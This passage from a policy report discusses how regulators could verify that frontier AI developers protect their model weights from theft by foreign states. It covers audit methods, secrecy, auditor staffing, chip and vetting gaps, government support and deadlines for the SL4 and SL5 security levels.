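| Document audit | The company has a policy and has put someone in charge of it | Whether anyone follows the policy |
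| On-site inspection | Who can enter, what equipment is there, and whether employees' accounts match the plan | Changes after the visit, and routes hidden in software |
| Penetration test | At least one way in exists | Routes that the testers did not try |
| Continuous monitoring | Who moved data, how much and when | Machines that the monitoring does not cover |

Document audits are cheap, and they can catch basic failures, such as a company being unable to list where it stores its weights. But they can be limited to checking paperwork. The first steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* include confirming that the company has policies for model assurance and keeps track of their versions, which Larkfield could do even while forty people have read access to the spare copy of its weights.

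Documents also go out of date. Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* notes that companies buying technology routinely accept audit reports and penetration test summaries that may be months or years old. In June 2026 NIST issued guidance encouraging organisations to keep their security plans in machine-readable form, so that software can update them as systems change. An auditor could then compare the plan with the systems on the day of the visit.

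A successful penetration test proves that a route exists, but a failed one proves much less. Suppose a foreign state's team would succeed in one attempt out of five. Equally skilled testers who tried once a quarter would fail all four times in 41 per cent of years. It would take 14 independent tests to bring the chance of failing every time below 5 per cent. At four a year that takes three and a half years, and the company will have replaced much of its equipment by then. The testers are also unlikely to be as skilled as the state's team, since the strongest attackers RAND describes can put 1,000 specialists on one operation.

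Continuous monitoring is better suited to the outgoing-data limit, which a sensor can measure constantly. But the company usually runs the sensors, and monitoring misses any server the company has forgotten. An inspector could test the monitoring by choosing machines at random, copying a harmless file the size of the weights from each, and checking whether this sets off an alarm. Penetration testers could use the same method to prove, without touching the real weights, that they could have taken them.

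### Keeping details secret without losing scrutiny

Outsiders need to know something about a company's defences to judge them, but a thief can plan around whatever the company describes in public. This is less of a problem for the standard itself. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have both published controls that foreign intelligence services can read, and engineers generally try to build defences that work even if the attacker knows the design. A company has much better reason to hide its unfixed flaws or the names of people with access to the weights.

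Companies could give the full details to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would see everything, but the public would have to trust it to object to poor security, and its files would attract spies. Companies could instead publish redacted summaries, which the American state laws allow. These give the public some information, though the company chooses what to remove. Assessors with security clearances could also test the company against attack methods that the government keeps classified, but they might be unable to explain to the company's engineers how they got in.

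Secrecy can also protect the government from scrutiny. The White House has not published its framework for assessing models. Semafor's *View* notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, though it says officials probably have little to hide yet and should keep knowledge of cyberattacks private. In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Confidential reports to an office that can be stopped from publishing might never lead to a public finding, so a law that relied on them would have to specify what the office must publish.

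A public register could require very little. Larkfield's entry might read: "Met SL3 on 1 August. The regulator's own assessors tested every location in June and found two serious faults, which the company has repaired." Customers and legislators would learn who tested the company and with what result, while a thief would learn almost nothing useful. If Larkfield had failed, the regulator could withhold the entry for 90 days while the company made repairs, then publish it whether or not they were finished.

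### Who would do the checking

Checking a dozen developers would not take many people. If a team of eight spent six weeks a year at each company, the work would take 576 person-weeks a year, or about 13 full-time jobs. The hard part is finding people who understand both AI computing clusters and espionage, can get a security clearance, and don't depend on a developer for their income.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that companies hire government-accredited auditors. The regulator would review the auditors' reports and could examine the riskiest systems itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Unlike RAND's security levels,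 these assurance levels describe how much confidence an auditor's finding deserves. A customer might reasonably prefer a company with strong evidence of SL3 to one with weak evidence of SL4.

Because there are few developers, an audit firm they pay may depend heavily on each one. A firm with four developers as clients could lose a quarter of its income by offending one. A regulator could assign auditors to companies and collect the fees itself, so that developers could not dismiss a strict auditor.

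CAISI, the federal government's own testing body, could do some of the work, but it is small. Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's technical staff are reputedly among the best in Washington, but neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to act on its findings. Singer and colleagues expect that California will also have to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating AI.

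A shortage of auditors can weaken a rule that looks strict. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, fell behind as more providers applied, and that some agencies used services it had not approved. CSET's *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University study, reports that the wider federal process for authorising computer systems remains a major obstacle to getting secure systems to the armed forces quickly. If developers had to wait months for an audit before they could use a new model, officials would face similar pressure to make exceptions.

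### How far developers are from SL4 and SL5

No outsider has published a measurement of any developer's security level, so the available estimates are expert judgements. Nevo, an author of RAND's original report on the levels, wrote in 2025 that if the country's security suddenly depended on protecting its AI systems against hostile states, it would be "years away" from being able to do so. He thought no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. *AI 2027*, a forecast published as a story the same year, put its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026.

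RAND's later view that SL5 is now possible applies only to running finished models. Training is harder to protect because it needs far more machines and more people who change the code. Nevo suggests starting with small pilot centres that only run models, followed by full-scale centres, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion centre would cost Larkfield five years of revenue.

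The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) gave the goal as three years or, ideally, less, so the date may have slipped a little. There are fewer public estimates for SL4, although a regulator might well choose it as the first level aimed at state attackers.

Chips are one reason for the long wait. An SL5 system needs processors that keep the weights unreadable even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Thiergart and colleagues explain that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected area in that computer's central processor, and that chipmakers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Present designs also can't stop an attacker from extracting data by combining operations that the chip allows individually. Researchers have proposed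 hardware that checks the order of operations. Developers could instead run only programs verified to be safe in every combination, but this would complicate their work. A developer that wants new security features must persuade chipmakers years in advance.

### What companies need from government

Even a rich developer can't buy everything it needs to defend against a state. Mitch and colleagues conducted interviews to identify help that only the government could give. They propose that the government share intelligence with developers and open its testing and vetting programmes to them. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked for AI developers at the time. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what might help than of what companies would accept.

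Intelligence is the clearest case. An agency might learn that a foreign service has tampered with a model of network switch, which Larkfield could not detect from its own logs. If someone at Larkfield holds a clearance, the agency can name the switch so that the company can replace it. Nevo recommends faster clearances for key employees, along with regular and emergency warnings about plans to steal or sabotage AI systems.

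Vetting is harder to arrange. The Task Force's draft sorts employees into five tiers, with basic checks at the bottom and interviews of employees and their references at the top. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company could come to a government clearance, but they doubt that it is enough. Nevo thinks employment law may need exceptions for AI companies and cites nuclear power as a precedent. Full clearances normally require American citizenship, and many AI researchers are foreigners, so a developer that required them could lose access to some of the people who built its model.

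The clearance system is also slow. ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Study* reports on research into security delays among defence suppliers by MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government. Reviews of companies with foreign owners or influence often took more than 40 weeks. A developer or audit firm with large foreign investors could therefore wait most of a year for approval before receiving any classified help.

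Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. They would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and employees' passwords, and the company would have to repair serious faults quickly. Commercial testers can't legally or practically copy all of this. But the agencies might withhold some flaws, because a flaw would be less useful against foreign targets once Larkfield had repaired it.

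### Requiring what nobody can yet build

Sceptics argue that no rule can require protection that does not exist. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states, and parts of the Task Force's draft support the sceptics. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for hidden content that could corrupt a model, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers, so they also require companies to invest in research. A law that demanded reliable screening now would force developers to stop work, break the law or find an auditor willing to call their present methods sufficient.

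A law could set a later date instead. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within roughly five years, before they had the technology to do it. Officials and Congress postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. This shows that a deadline can push an industry to develop something it says it can't build. Exhaust is much easier to check than security, however, because an inspector can measure it and there is no attacker looking for a way around the converter. A deadline for SL5 would work best for the parts an inspector can measure, such as the chips' features or the limit on outgoing data.

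The government could also pay for some of the work. Nevo proposes public money for chip research, pilot centres and later full-scale ones, which the government would own and run with private partners. His aim is "optionality", the ability to secure the country's models quickly if necessary without slowing developers down before then. This answers much of the objection about competition with China, but someone would still have to decide when to use the option. If a company waited until tests showed a finished model to be dangerous, and then took six months to switch on SL5, a foreign intelligence service would have those six months to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues see a company close to automating AI research as the main user of SL5, and they note that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. SL5 might therefore be ready only after the first model that needs it.

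The strictest reply is to limit what companies may train before the protection exists. Under Ayobami's proposal, a developer that expected a model to reach the highest risk level before its next tests would have to apply the required safeguards first or stop developing the model. A developer could always comply by waiting, but that could be very expensive, and foreign rivals would not have to wait. The rule also depends on predicting a model's abilities before training ends, which developers have failed to do before.

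If the prediction turned out too low, the developer could move the finished model to one of Nevo's pilot centres, which he would also use as emergency shelters for models that prove critical only after training. The centre would protect the weights from then on, but they might already have been stolen from the training cluster.
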